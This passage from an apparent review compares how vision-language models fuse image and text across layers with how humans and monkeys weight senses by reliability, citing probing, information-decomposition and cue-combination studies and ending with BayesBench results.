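Palacios and colleagues found that a probe on the last position roughly matched the full model's accuracy at around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in InternVL2-8B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision. The logit lens reached that accuracy only in later layers. In the layers between, the answer was present in a form that the output stage could not yet use.

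Song and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL answer from intermediate layers, which amounts to using a logit lens. Accuracy was nearly zero before layer 18, so they concluded that fusion was incomplete until then. But the model may equally have combined the image and text well before layer 18 and still have been converting the result into a word.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Palacios and colleagues checked the middle layers by training them. Fine-tuning only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model on images gave 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning, while training the other 21 layers gave 93.7%. The gap was smaller for LLaVA-OneVision, at 100.4% versus 98.0%. The middle layers are evidently the best place to learn fusion, though the outer layers can learn much of it too.

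Similarity measures compare vectors from pictures with vectors from text. Palacios and colleagues gave each model a question with a picture, then the same question with a caption in place of the picture. Using the vectors at the last position, they checked whether prompts that were neighbours in one version were also neighbours in the other. After fine-tuning, the two versions matched most closely at about layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B, and 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision. These layers are close to those where the interventions did the most damage.

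### Partial information decomposition

None of these methods says whether an answer came from the picture, from the words or from the two together. Partial information decomposition (PID) tries to. It starts from mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If $X_V$ stands for the visual source, $X_L$ for the language source and $Y$ for the answer, PID splits the total into four parts:

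$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

Imagine a model that sees a photo of a coin, reads a sentence and answers a question.

- $R$ is redundant information, which either source supplies alone. The photo shows heads, the sentence says "the coin shows heads", and the question asks which side is up.
- $U_V$ is vision-unique. The question is the same, but the sentence doesn't mention the side.
- $U_L$ is language-unique. The question asks whether the coin belongs to Anna or Ben, and only the sentence says.
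- $S$ is synergistic. The sentence says that a second coin, outside the photo, landed heads, and the question asks whether the two coins match. The photo alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, and so does the sentence alone. Together they settle the matter, so $S$ is one bit and the other terms are zero.

Data can provide only three quantities: the total information, the information from vision alone ($R + U_V$) and the information from language alone ($R + U_L$). Three quantities aren't enough to determine four unknowns, so every version of PID needs an extra rule that defines redundancy, and different rules give different answers.

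Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied PID to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of question about photographs. The two sources were the average vector over the image positions and the average vector over the question positions. Vision-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined, while language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19. At the final layer, about 82% of the total was language-unique and about 6% was vision-unique. The paper reports synergy of under 2%, but the figures in its table give 2.5% to 11%, depending on the task. It concludes that these models mostly translate visual evidence into language and then reason in language, with little fusion.

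The label "language-unique" is misleading here because it refers to where information is stored, regardless of where it came from. In the two-coin example, once the model has computed that the coins match and stored "yes" at the text positions, the answer can be read from those positions alone. PID then counts the whole bit as language-unique, although neither input could have supplied it alone. A model that fused its inputs perfectly would also have a high language-unique share.

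Averaging over positions could also hide synergy. Suppose the photo has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the question asks for the colour of the shape on the left. The average over all patches may preserve the fact that red and blue are both present but lose where each one was. The data would then no longer contain the combination of question and picture needed to determine the answer. Wu and colleagues found similar curves with other ways of summarising the positions, but taking the maximum over positions, for instance, also loses the arrangement.

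Wu and colleagues also ran a knockout relevant to the translation account, blocking the route from image tokens to question tokens at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If the language-unique information had come from the picture by that route, most of it should have disappeared. Instead it rose by 8% for questions about spatial relations and by 10% for one type of attribute question, and it never fell by more than about 3%. Wu and colleagues interpret the increases as the model compensating for the loss. But with the route blocked, question positions can hold almost no information about the picture, so a simpler explanation is that much of the measured information came from the wording of the question all along. For example, "Is the shirt red or blue?" rules out most answers even without the image.

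The estimates are shaky. Wu and colleagues define redundancy as the smaller of the two single-source amounts, which forces the weaker source's unique term to zero. Yet for questions about an object's category, their table gives 15.4 bits as unique to language and 5.3 bits as unique to vision. The totals average about 22 bits, enough to pick one answer out of four million. The researchers do warn readers not to take the absolute values literally.

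Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked instead how the final predictions of 26 models depend on the two inputs. They ran each model with both inputs, and then with one input replaced by noise of a similar scale. Synergy was high on two of four benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. As in the coin puzzle, neither input is much use alone, because the question names the object and only the picture shows whether it is there. Synergy was lower on the other two, a medical benchmark and one about perception errors, where models relied more on language. Vision-unique information was small on every benchmark, as one might expect, since a picture without a question rarely determines an answer.

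These findings don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because an answer can depend jointly on both inputs, as Xiu and colleagues found, even if the information it uses is entirely at text positions by the last layer. The deletion and knockout experiments provide reasonably good evidence that visual information moves into the text positions, and the PID percentages add little to that evidence.

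### One model, several answers

Many groups have studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so comparing their results shows how much of the disagreement comes from method alone. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Through the LENS*. They sorted the model's vectors at each of three layers into 8,192 neighbourhoods of similar vectors. They called a neighbourhood "mixed" if neither image patches nor text tokens made up 80% of its members.

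| Method, applied to LLaVA-1.5 | Source | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling attention from text to image | Liu and colleagues | 0–1, 7–11 and 14 matter most |
| Removing the image in five-layer windows | Palacios and colleagues | largest loss around 8 |
| Comparing picture prompts with caption prompts | Palacios and colleagues | closest match at 6–13 |
| Probing for the answer | Palacios and colleagues | plateau around 14 |
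| Zeroing image tokens | Song and colleagues | little effect after 18–20, except near 29 |
| PID on averaged vectors | Wu and colleagues | language-unique share climbs from about 19 |
| Counting mixed neighbourhoods | Kachko and colleagues | none at 8, 55 at 16, 472 at 29 |

Most rows in the table fit a sequence in which text positions take up visual information mainly between layers 7 and 14, the answer becomes decodable towards the end of that range, and the image tokens are nearly redundant after layer 20.

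Attention passes each image vector through a learned transformation before adding it to a text position, so information can cross while the image and text vectors stay in separate regions. The absence of mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, about where removing the image does the most damage, therefore doesn't rule out image and text being combined there. Kachko and colleagues found a hint of this when they pushed layer 8 image vectors towards the centre of neighbourhoods made up mostly of text, and the model's output shifted towards the corresponding concept. The median score was 1.24 on a scale up to 2, compared with 1.31 for neighbourhoods made up mostly of images.

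Mixed neighbourhoods therefore measure resemblance, which comes much later than transfer. Even at layer 29, they made up less than 6% of the total. They also compare image patches with text tokens, whereas the caption comparison uses only the last position of the prompt. This difference alone can make two similarity measures give different results for the same model.

### Real differences between models

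A fair comparison between models uses the same method for each. With the five-layer windows used on both models, the most sensitive point is about a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B and a little under halfway through LLaVA-OneVision. This difference is probably real, but its cause is unknown because the two models differ in their language model, image encoder and training data.

Claims about other models rest on weaker comparisons. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that Google's PaliGemma integrates the image only near the end of the network, which has 18 layers in the 3-billion-parameter version. They found that the image vectors barely change through most of the network. Copying image vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 hardly changed the output, while copying text vectors the same way changed it greatly.

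This shows that image vectors are stable, but it doesn't show at which layers the text uses them. Liu and colleagues froze LLaVA-1.5's image vectors and retrained the model, which lost almost no performance even though its text uses the image from the early layers.

Shanbhag and colleagues also report that attention to image tokens stays low until the last layers. But they averaged over individual tokens, and the image takes up 1,024 of them, so an average weight of 0.0005 per token adds up to about half of all attention. They used only 100 to 200 samples and did not block the image layer by layer, so late fusion in PaliGemma remains a conjecture.

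The claim of immediate fusion is even weaker. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) added a printed instruction such as "Rate this image as 8/10" to street photographs and compared each model's vectors for the altered and original photos. The paper defines the fusion layer as the first layer where the cosine similarity between these vectors exceeds 0.95. Gemma-3-4b first exceeded this threshold at layer 1 and Gemma-4-E4B at layer 2.

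But the words were printed on the image, so the measure compares two images and doesn't show how image tokens and text tokens combine. High similarity could mean that the printed words had made little difference by that layer. Shalankin's other results support this explanation, since a probe could not reliably identify the number printed on the photo until layer 12 in Gemma-3-4b.

Qwen3-VL is the best candidate for an unusual architecture. Kachko and colleagues counted 464 mixed neighbourhoods at layer 9 of the 8-billion-parameter version, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27, so image and text vectors mixed, separated and partly mixed again. Most models insert the picture once, before the first layer. Qwen3-VL's DeepStack design adds further visual features at several early layers, which could explain the early mixing. However, three layers give only a rough picture of the trend, and nobody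 has compared Qwen3-VL with a version that lacks DeepStack. A knockout experiment on Qwen3-VL would also be useful, since the LLaVA results show that mixing and transfer do not always occur together.

All of these results concern ordinary questions, and a model may settle contradictions between picture and text at other layers.

### Depth is partly a design choice

A model's designers can also decide where fusion happens, as Flamingo's designers did with its cross-attention layers. *From Pixels to Prompts* gives two earlier examples, ViLBERT and LXMERT.

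Liu and colleagues showed that designers can also choose the layers at which a LLaVA-style model combines image and text. They rebuilt the model so that the image vectors never change inside the language model and the text can draw on them only at a few selected layers. After retraining, three versions with different language models kept about 98% of their original accuracy while using 4% of the original computation on image tokens. The model evidently doesn't need to combine the two modalities at most of the layers where it could.

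The choice of layers is not entirely free. Liu and colleagues picked layers that the original model already relied on. When Palacios and colleagues fine-tuned blocks of eight layers at various depths, blocks in the early-to-middle part of the network worked best. They attribute this to the language model forming its most abstract representations in those layers while training on text, before it processes any images.

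### Network depth and cortical stage

The cortex and vision-language models both process each modality separately before combining it with others. This is a weak parallel because the separation follows from how each system is built. Eyes and ears are different organs, and engineers usually train the image encoder before connecting it to the language model.

Counting layers is a poor way to match a model's layers to stages of visual processing in the brain. By layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5's language model, the text has passed through eight layers, but the image has passed through those eight and a 24-layer encoder before them, so it is more than halfway through the network. If anything in the model corresponds to V1, it is inside the encoder, not in the early layers of the language model. Researchers have instead matched layers directly to brain recordings.

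Brains and vision-language models differ most clearly in what feeds back into visual processing. V1 receives signals from auditory and association areas, whereas the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to a question that follows the image. Shanbhag and colleagues measured the attention from image tokens to text tokens in Qwen2-VL and found that it was exactly zero.

Several modified designs still prevent image tokens from drawing on text that follows the picture. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) and *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) let image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so the top left corner of a picture can draw on the bottom right. *DeepSpeed-VisualChat* (2023) proposes that image tokens attend only to themselves, which also excludes text that comes before the picture. The frozen image vectors in the design by Liu and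 colleagues have the same effect.

Three arrangements let text influence the image tokens. The simplest is to put the question before the image. PaliGemma lets all input tokens, both image and text, attend to one another. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) changes an ordinary model's attention mask during fine-tuning so that image tokens can attend to a question that follows them. This doesn't require retraining the language model from scratch.

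Even these arrangements resemble lateral connections in the cortex more than feedback. An image token at layer 10 can use the output of layer 9 at the text positions, but it can't alter earlier layers or the image encoder. If the encoder has discarded a detail needed to answer the question, later layers can't retrieve it from the image.

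## How do people weight one sense against another?

An average weighted by reliability predicts surprisingly well how much each sense counts in a person's combined estimate, at least when both senses carry information about the same thing. Ernst (2006) gives two advantages of such redundant cues. If one is missing or poor, the other can take its place, and an estimate that uses both can be more reliable than one based on either alone. Weighting by reliability maximizes this gain in reliability.

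### The reliability-weighted rule

Suppose sight gives a reading $x_V$ of an object's position and hearing gives a reading $x_A$. Each reading is the true position plus Gaussian noise, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$. Neither sense is wrong on average, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. An observer who combines them takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{s} = w_V\,x_V + (1 - w_V)\,x_A$$

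The weights add up to one, so this estimate is right on average whatever $w_V$ is. The choice of $w_V$ affects only how much the estimate varies from one occasion to the next:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) = w_V^2\,\sigma_V^2 + (1 - w_V)^2\,\sigma_A^2$$

The variance is smallest where its derivative, $2w_V\sigma_V^2 - 2(1 - w_V)\sigma_A^2$, equals zero. Solving for $w_V$ gives

$$w_V = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_A^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2}$$

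Each cue's weight is therefore its share of the total reliability. Putting this weight back into the formula for the variance gives

$$\sigma_{VA}^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_A^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_{VA}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_V^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_A^2}$$

The reliabilities of the two cues add, so the combined estimate has a lower variance than either cue alone, and even a very poor second cue helps a little. Researchers call the rule maximum-likelihood estimation (MLE) because, with Gaussian noise, the estimate is also the position that makes the two readings most probable.

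In this example, a source appears to be at 0° by sight and at 5° by hearing, and the hearing estimate has a standard deviation of 2°. The table shows what happens as the image gets blurrier.

| Standard deviation of sight | Weight on sight | Weight on hearing | Estimate | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1° | 0.89° |
| 2° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5° | 1.41° |
| 4° | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4° | 1.79° |

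Hearing is equally precise in every row, yet its weight quadruples from the first row to the last. Combining the senses improves precision most in the middle row, where the two are equally good. There the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. In the other two rows it is about 11% lower than that of the better sense alone.

The derivation assumes that both readings come from the same source. People come close to following the rule when the readings differ only slightly, and *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (Liu, Huang and Zeng, 2026) reviews evidence that they combine cues less as the difference grows.

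### A ridge seen and felt

The older explanation of how people resolve conflicts between sight and touch was "visual capture", the idea that vision overrides touch. In a 1964 experiment, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle, and sight almost entirely determined the shape they perceived. But when people judged how rough a surface was, they weighted sight and touch about equally.

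In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether the reliability rule could explain both results. Four people judged the height of a ridge that was 55 mm tall on average. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back where the ridge was supposed to be. A mirror hid the hand, so the experimenters could make the seen ridge and the felt ridge different heights. They also made vision less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth, using four levels of noise.

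They first tested each sense alone. On each trial, an observer either saw or felt two ridges and chose the taller. The threshold was the height difference that an observer judged correctly 84% of the time, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch. For vision, it rose from about 4% without noise to about 20% at the highest noise level. Under the rule, these thresholds give vision a weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

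In the next trials, participants used both sight and touch to compare two ridges, one of which had seen and felt heights that differed by up to 6 mm. The experimenters found the ordinary ridge, with no such conflict, that seemed equally tall. For example, if the seen height is 58 mm, the felt height is 52 mm, and the matching ordinary ridge measures 56.8 mm, the weight on vision is (56.8 − 52) / (58 − 52), or 0.8. The measured weights on vision fell as the image became noisier, and they stayed close to the predictions. The same rule accounted for what looked like capture by vision with a clean image and capture by touch with the noisiest image.

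The noise level changed at random between trials, and observers got no feedback on their answers, so they must have set the weights again during the one second that each ridge was present. None of the four observers noticed the conflicts.

### Blobs and clicks

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, applied the same method to the ventriloquist illusion. Their observers judged which of two events was further to the left. Each event was a faint blob of light lasting 15 ms, a click, or both together. The experimenters set the apparent position of the click by delaying it slightly at one ear, and blurred the blobs to make them hard to locate.

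When people located the click alone, their judgments had a standard deviation of about 6°. For the blobs alone, it ranged from about 1° for the smallest to about 20° for the largest. In the conflict trials, the blob and click were up to 10° apart, and Alais and Burr asked observers to imagine them as a single event, like a ball hitting the screen. With a small blob, people placed the event close to the light, as they do at a ventriloquist's show. With a blob 64° wide, they placed it close to the click, which is the reverse illusion. With a blob 32° wide, they placed it near the midpoint. The predictions were calculated only from the single-sense trials, with nothing adjusted to fit the combined trials, and they were very close to the data.

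The blur that produces a blob 64° wide would make most scenes unrecognisable. So much blur was needed for sound to dominate because the click was unusually hard to locate, with only one of the cues that ears normally use. Alais and Burr estimate that a blur of about 10° would be enough with natural sounds. That is still a lot of blur, which explains why hardly anyone notices sound capturing sight in daily life.

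### Why the variance test is stronger

The shift in average position is the more striking result, but it doesn't by itself show that people combine the senses. In the first row of the table, someone who can't combine them, and who goes by sight on 80% of trials and by hearing on the other 20%, would still give an average answer of 1°, exactly what the rule predicts.

The spread of the answers is very different. It includes the noise in each sense and also the jumps between 0° and 5°:

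$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 5^2 = 5.6$$

That is a standard deviation of about 2.4°, compared with 0.89° for real averaging. Even if sight and hearing agree, so that the last term disappears, the switcher's standard deviation is 1.26°, which is worse than sight alone. Averaging can make an observer more precise than the better sense, which switching can never do, and this is why Alais and Burr call the reduction in variance the more stringent test.

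The test is also weak because the variance hardly changes near the best weight. Someone in the first row who gave sight a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would have a standard deviation of 0.92° instead of 0.89°, a difference no ordinary experiment could detect. A convincing experiment therefore needs to show both the drop in variance, which is good evidence that people average, and the shift in position, which is better evidence about the weights they use.

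Ernst and Banks found that people's thresholds for ridges they saw and felt together were close to the predicted ones. Alais and Burr used the amount of visual blur at which each of their six observers did about equally well by sight and by hearing, because the rule predicts the largest gain there. Averaged over observers, the combined threshold was lower than the mean of the two single thresholds by a factor of 1.425, compared with a predicted 1.414.

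The match makes the results look a little better than they were, because individual results were much noisier. Alais and Burr say that two of the six observers did significantly better with both senses than with their better single sense, though only one of the six probabilities they list is below 0.05. The group did do better with both senses (p = 0.01), and no observer differed significantly from the prediction in this comparison. At other blur levels, two of the three observers with full results sometimes did worse than the rule predicts, significantly so in one case.

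One possible reason is that the noise in the two senses is not quite independent. If two equally reliable cues have noise with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them lowers the standard deviation by only 13%, compared with 29% if the noise were independent. Combining the cues could also add noise.

### How neurons could do it

To follow the rule literally, the brain would have to know the variance of each sense within a second, possibly in a new situation. Ernst and Banks pointed out that the brain might not need to calculate any variances, because the pattern of activity across many neurons can carry the same information.

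Neuroscientists call such a pattern a population code. Each neuron has a preferred value, such as a position, and fires less the further the stimulus is from it. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity around the right position, while a blurred one produces a broad hump. Multiplying the visual and auditory patterns position by position gives a product that peaks closer to whichever pattern was sharper. If both patterns are Gaussian, the product peaks exactly at the reliability-weighted average.

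Neurons may not need to multiply. In 2006 Ma and colleagues showed that neurons can get the best possible estimate just by adding their inputs if their firing is "Poisson-like", meaning roughly that the variance of a neuron's spike count grows in proportion to its mean. Suppose both senses have populations of such neurons, with response curves of the same width, and a more reliable stimulus produces proportionally more spikes. Each spike then acts as one rough reading of position, which is the preferred position of the neuron that fired it.

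Suppose the visual neurons fire 80 spikes centred on 0° and the auditory neurons fire 20 spikes centred on 5°. The average over all 100 spikes is 1°, as in the first row of the table. If blur cuts the visual response to 5 spikes, the average over the remaining 25 moves to 4°, as in the last row. The average weights the two senses correctly even though no neuron has computed a variance or a weight. This works only if the amount of activity reflects how reliable each sense is, as it did in the networks that Orhan and Ma trained.

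### Recordings from monkeys

The best physiological evidence comes from monkeys judging their heading, the direction in which they are moving. One cue is optic flow, the pattern of motion that moving creates across the field of view. The other comes from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, which sense the head's acceleration. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* (2012) reviews experiments in which a screen supplied the optic flow, a moving platform supplied the vestibular cue, or both were presented together. The experimenters made the optic flow more or less reliable by changing its coherence, the share of dots on the screen that moved consistently.

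Gu and colleagues trained monkeys to report whether they had moved forwards and slightly left or forwards and slightly right by looking at one of two targets. They set the coherence of the visual motion so that the two cues were about equally reliable, which is when the predicted gain is largest. One monkey had a threshold of 3.5° with the vestibular cue and 3.6° with the visual one. The rule predicts a threshold of about 2.5° with both cues together, and the monkey's measured threshold was 2.3°.

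While the monkeys did the task, the team recorded neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), a part of visual cortex well beyond V1. About 60% of neurons there respond selectively to heading from either cue. The vestibular response disappeared after surgeons removed the balance organs on both sides, which shows that it depends on signals from those organs.

These neurons come in two kinds. "Congruent" cells prefer the same heading for both cues, and they distinguish small differences in heading better with both cues than with one. "Opposite" cells prefer roughly opposite headings, and they distinguish these differences less well with both cues. When a congruent cell happened to fire more than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose that cell's preferred side, but opposite cells showed no clear link of this kind. The monkeys therefore seem to rely on the cells that benefit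 from combining the cues. Opposite cells might help to separate the animal's own motion from the motion of objects around it, but this is still a hypothesis.

Morgan and colleagues then measured how single MSTd neurons combine their inputs. They presented all 64 pairings of eight visual and eight vestibular headings. A weighted sum of a neuron's two separate responses explained about 90% of the variance in its combined response, and more complicated formulas added only 1 or 2%. When coherence fell, the visual weight fell and the vestibular weight rose.

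This was puzzling because the theory of simple addition did not require the weights to change, and it is hard to see how connections between neurons could change strength from moment to moment when the brain doesn't know in advance how good the next stimulus will be.

### Divisive normalisation

Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, propose that the connections stay fixed and only appear to change. Each model neuron first adds its two inputs with fixed weights $d_1$ and $d_2$. It then raises the sum to a power, and divides the result by the average activity of the whole population:

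$$E = d_1 I_1 + d_2 I_2, \qquad R = \frac{E^n}{\alpha^n + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E_j^n}$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the inputs from the two senses, $R$ is the neuron's response, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how strong a stimulus has to be before the division matters much.

The division is what makes the weights seem to shift. In the simplest case, with $n = 1$, the apparent weights are

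$$w_{vis} = \frac{\alpha + k c_{vis}}{\alpha + k(c_{vis} + c_{vest})}, \qquad w_{vest} = \frac{\alpha + k c_{vest}}{\alpha + k(c_{vis} + c_{vest})}$$

where $c_{vis}$ and $c_{vest}$ are the strengths of the two stimuli and $k$ is a constant. Each weight is the fraction of its solo strength that an input keeps when the other input joins it. Set $\alpha$, $k$ and the vestibular strength to 1. With a visual strength of 3, the visual weight is 4/5 and the vestibular weight is 2/5. Lower the visual strength to 1 and both become 2/3. A strong visual stimulus already drives up the population's activity by itself, so adding a weak vestibular one increases the division only slightly. The weak input suffers much more from the company of the strong one.

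These weights apply to a neuron's responses and don't have to add up to one. They are related to, but not the same as, the cue weights in a person's or monkey's judgements.

The same equation also reproduces the older findings from the superior colliculus. It produces inverse effectiveness because raising the sum to a power greater than one makes responses to pairs of faint stimuli superadditive, and the division removes this effect as the stimuli get stronger. It produces the spatial rule because a sound far from a neuron's receptive field adds little to that neuron's input but still raises the activity of the population, so it can lower the neuron's response to a light.

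The shifting weights are weak evidence for this model in particular because, as Ohshiro and colleagues concede, other models in which responses level off could produce the same shift. Their more distinctive prediction is that a stimulus that excites a neuron when presented alone can suppress the neuron's response to a more effective stimulus. A rival model based on subtraction didn't produce this effect in their simulations. They mention preliminary recordings from MSTd that support the prediction.

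They also concede that optimal weighting does not require normalisation, since simple addition is enough in the theory of Ma and colleagues, and they leave open what role normalisation plays in that theory. Fetsch and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of reliability-based cue weighting during multisensory integration*, found that single neurons combine visual and vestibular inputs in a way that is broadly consistent with theories of optimal computation. According to *Decoding self-motion*, the weights estimated from MSTd activity are also related to those in the animals' behaviour. So the neural signals change as optimal weighting requires, even if the circuit that produces them is uncertain.

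Researchers still debate that circuit. *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* treats normalisation as a standard explanation for MSTd and for a second area, VPS, where adding the visual cue lowers the response below its level for the vestibular cue alone. *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination* proposes instead that such suppression can come from neurons computing a weighted average. An average of two numbers lies between them, so such a neuron should respond less to both stimuli together than to the more effective one alone. On this view, researchers may have overlooked these neurons because they were looking for enhancement.

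### Where people depart from the rule

The clearest departure came from Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), a year before the study of blobs and clicks. In *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, ten people judged whether one event was to the left or right of another. The visual stimulus was a bump in a three-dimensional pattern of dots, shown with five levels of visual noise, and the sound was a burst of noise over headphones. In the conflict trials, the bump was 1.5° left of centre and the sound was 1.5° right of it.

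The weight people gave vision fell from about 0.8 with the least noise to about 0.5 with the most, so reliability mattered. But at every noise level, they gave vision more weight than the rule predicted from their performance with each sense alone.

Alais and Burr offered several reasons why their results differed from those of Battaglia and colleagues. Two of these don't fit the procedure that Battaglia and colleagues describe. Alais and Burr say that the subjects in that experiment judged depth and that the two events came at the same time, but the subjects judged left from right and the events came half a second apart. A more plausible reason is that the sound in the conflict trials was always to the right of the image, so hearing could have recalibrated to sight over hundreds of trials. Alais and Burr also trained their observers extensively on the sounds, and think it reasonable to encourage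 people to trust the sense they normally rely on less. Battaglia and colleagues reported no thresholds for the combined trials, so their experiment lacks the stronger of the two tests.

People sometimes overweight a sense other than vision. *Effect of vibration during visual-inertial integration on human heading perception* compares several studies of heading and finds that in all of them, subjects on average gave the inertial cue, the felt motion of the body, more weight than its reliability warranted. Training could explain this in monkeys that had learned the inertial task first, but people with no training showed it too. Another possible explanation was that the inertial cue's reliability never changed during the experiments, but vibrating the subjects to vary that reliability did not remove the bias.

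The averages also hide large differences between individuals. In the heading studies that reported individual weights, the excess seemed to come from one of three monkeys and two of seven people. A group average slightly off the rule may therefore combine several people who follow the rule with a few who are far from it.

Attention also affects the weights. Rohe and Noppeney (2018) found that the weights in people's answers, and in the activity of the intraparietal sulcus, depended partly on which sense people were attending to and which one they had to report. The sense they had to report would make no difference if people formed a single combined estimate from reliability alone. The rule of weighting by reliability describes adults, because children's senses have to calibrate each other first, as Alais and Burr (2019) argue.

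Despite this, researchers have kept the Bayesian approach. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) defend it in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, noting that extra parameters within the same framework captured both the bias towards vision and the differences in how individual listeners weight sound and sight. Battaglia and colleagues, for example, gave their model observer a prior expectation that vision is precise. The observer then underestimates the noise in the image and gives vision too much weight, and the predicted weights closely match the measured ones.

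Such a bias makes the combined estimate only slightly less precise, so people are under little pressure to correct it. If both senses have a standard deviation of 2° and someone gives vision a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the standard deviation of the combined estimate rises from 1.41° to 1.52°, still well below that of either sense alone.

A model can fit anything if it gains a parameter whenever it fails. Battaglia and colleagues limited this flexibility by using one prior for all ten people and all five noise levels, and the model still has to match the decline in visual weight. But they chose the prior after seeing the data it was meant to explain. They acknowledge that a proper test would use the same prior to predict people's judgements of other stimuli.

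## Do vision-language models weight image and text by reliability?

Vision-language models usually give less weight to an image or text when it is degraded, as the reliability rule prescribes for people. In most of the models tested, though, the shift is smaller than the rule prescribes. Some of the shift may also come from models that answer from one source on some trials and from the other on the rest.

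Three studies provide most of the evidence. Two asked models for a number, such as a length or position, so that an answer could fall between the two cues. The third asked for a word or short phrase and measured the probability the model gave each of two conflicting answers.

### Lengths, positions and distances

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Julian Ma, Jun Wang and Zafeirios Fountas introduce a set of tests called BayesBench. In three of its four tasks, a model estimates the ratio of two lines, the position of a marker on a line, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. It gets a picture, a text version of the same thing, or both. For the lines and the marker, the text version is a drawing made of typed characters, and for the path it is a long description of the route. (The fourth task, estimating how long a transcribed conversation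 lasted, has no pictures.)

The tests covered nine models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Mistral 24B, Phi-4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. Each prompt included some earlier trials and the model's answers to them, which the model could use to predict the next value.

When people make such estimates, their answers drift towards the middle of the range they have been seeing, and so did Llama-4 Maverick's. A Bayesian observer behaves this way because it averages the stimulus $x$ with the value it expects, $\mu_p$:

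$$\hat{s} = (1 - w_p)\,x + w_p\,\mu_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{\tau_p}{\tau_p + \tau_x}$$

Here $\tau_x$ is the reliability of the stimulus and $\tau_p$ is the reliability of the expectation. If the observer expects 0.4 and sees 0.6, a weight of $w_p = 0.25$ on the expectation gives an answer of 0.55. Blur makes the stimulus less reliable, so $w_p$ should rise. If $w_p$ rises to 0.5, the answer moves from 0.55 to 0.5.

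The Bayesian Consistency Score measures how consistently a model's $w_p$ changes in the right direction. Ma, Wang and Fountas made five changes to each of the three picture tasks, all of which should raise $w_p$. Two added blur, one lengthened the history of earlier trials, and two changed the instructions. For each change, a model scores +1 if its $w_p$ rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if $w_p$ exceeds 0.9, because it is then almost ignoring the stimulus. All nine models had positive totals over the three tasks, from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, out of a possible 15.

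This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The score measures the balance between a stimulus and an expectation, not between an image and a text. For the two blur conditions, the researchers used only answers to pictures without text. One of the changed instructions said the model "should behave like a Bayesian observer", so a point there may only mean that the model followed the instruction. The score also counts only the direction of a shift, so a tiny shift earns as much as one of the right size.

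The comparison between single and paired inputs is more relevant here. In the line task, many models gave a blurred picture less weight relative to the text, as the rule requires. The path task exposed a failure in GPT-5 Mini, one of the most accurate models. Its error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the picture alone, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. The 0.2 was still the lowest picture-only error of the nine models.

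If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the rule gives the picture a weight of $0.01^2 / (0.01^2 + 0.2^2)$, or about 0.0025. GPT-5 Mini should have almost ignored the picture, but the picture still affected its answers. Even a weight of 0.1 on the picture would produce an error of about 0.022, about twice the error from the text alone.

GPT-5 Mini's skill with the text probably came from reasoning, which the researchers could reduce but not turn off. A model can therefore be very good at reading one cue without being good at judging how much weight to give the other.

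Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, had its lowest error with both inputs in all three tasks, and it beat a reliability-weighted average of its own single-input answers. Of the three studies' results, this is the closest to the test of reduced variance in people, though not quite the same because the error combines variance with any constant bias.

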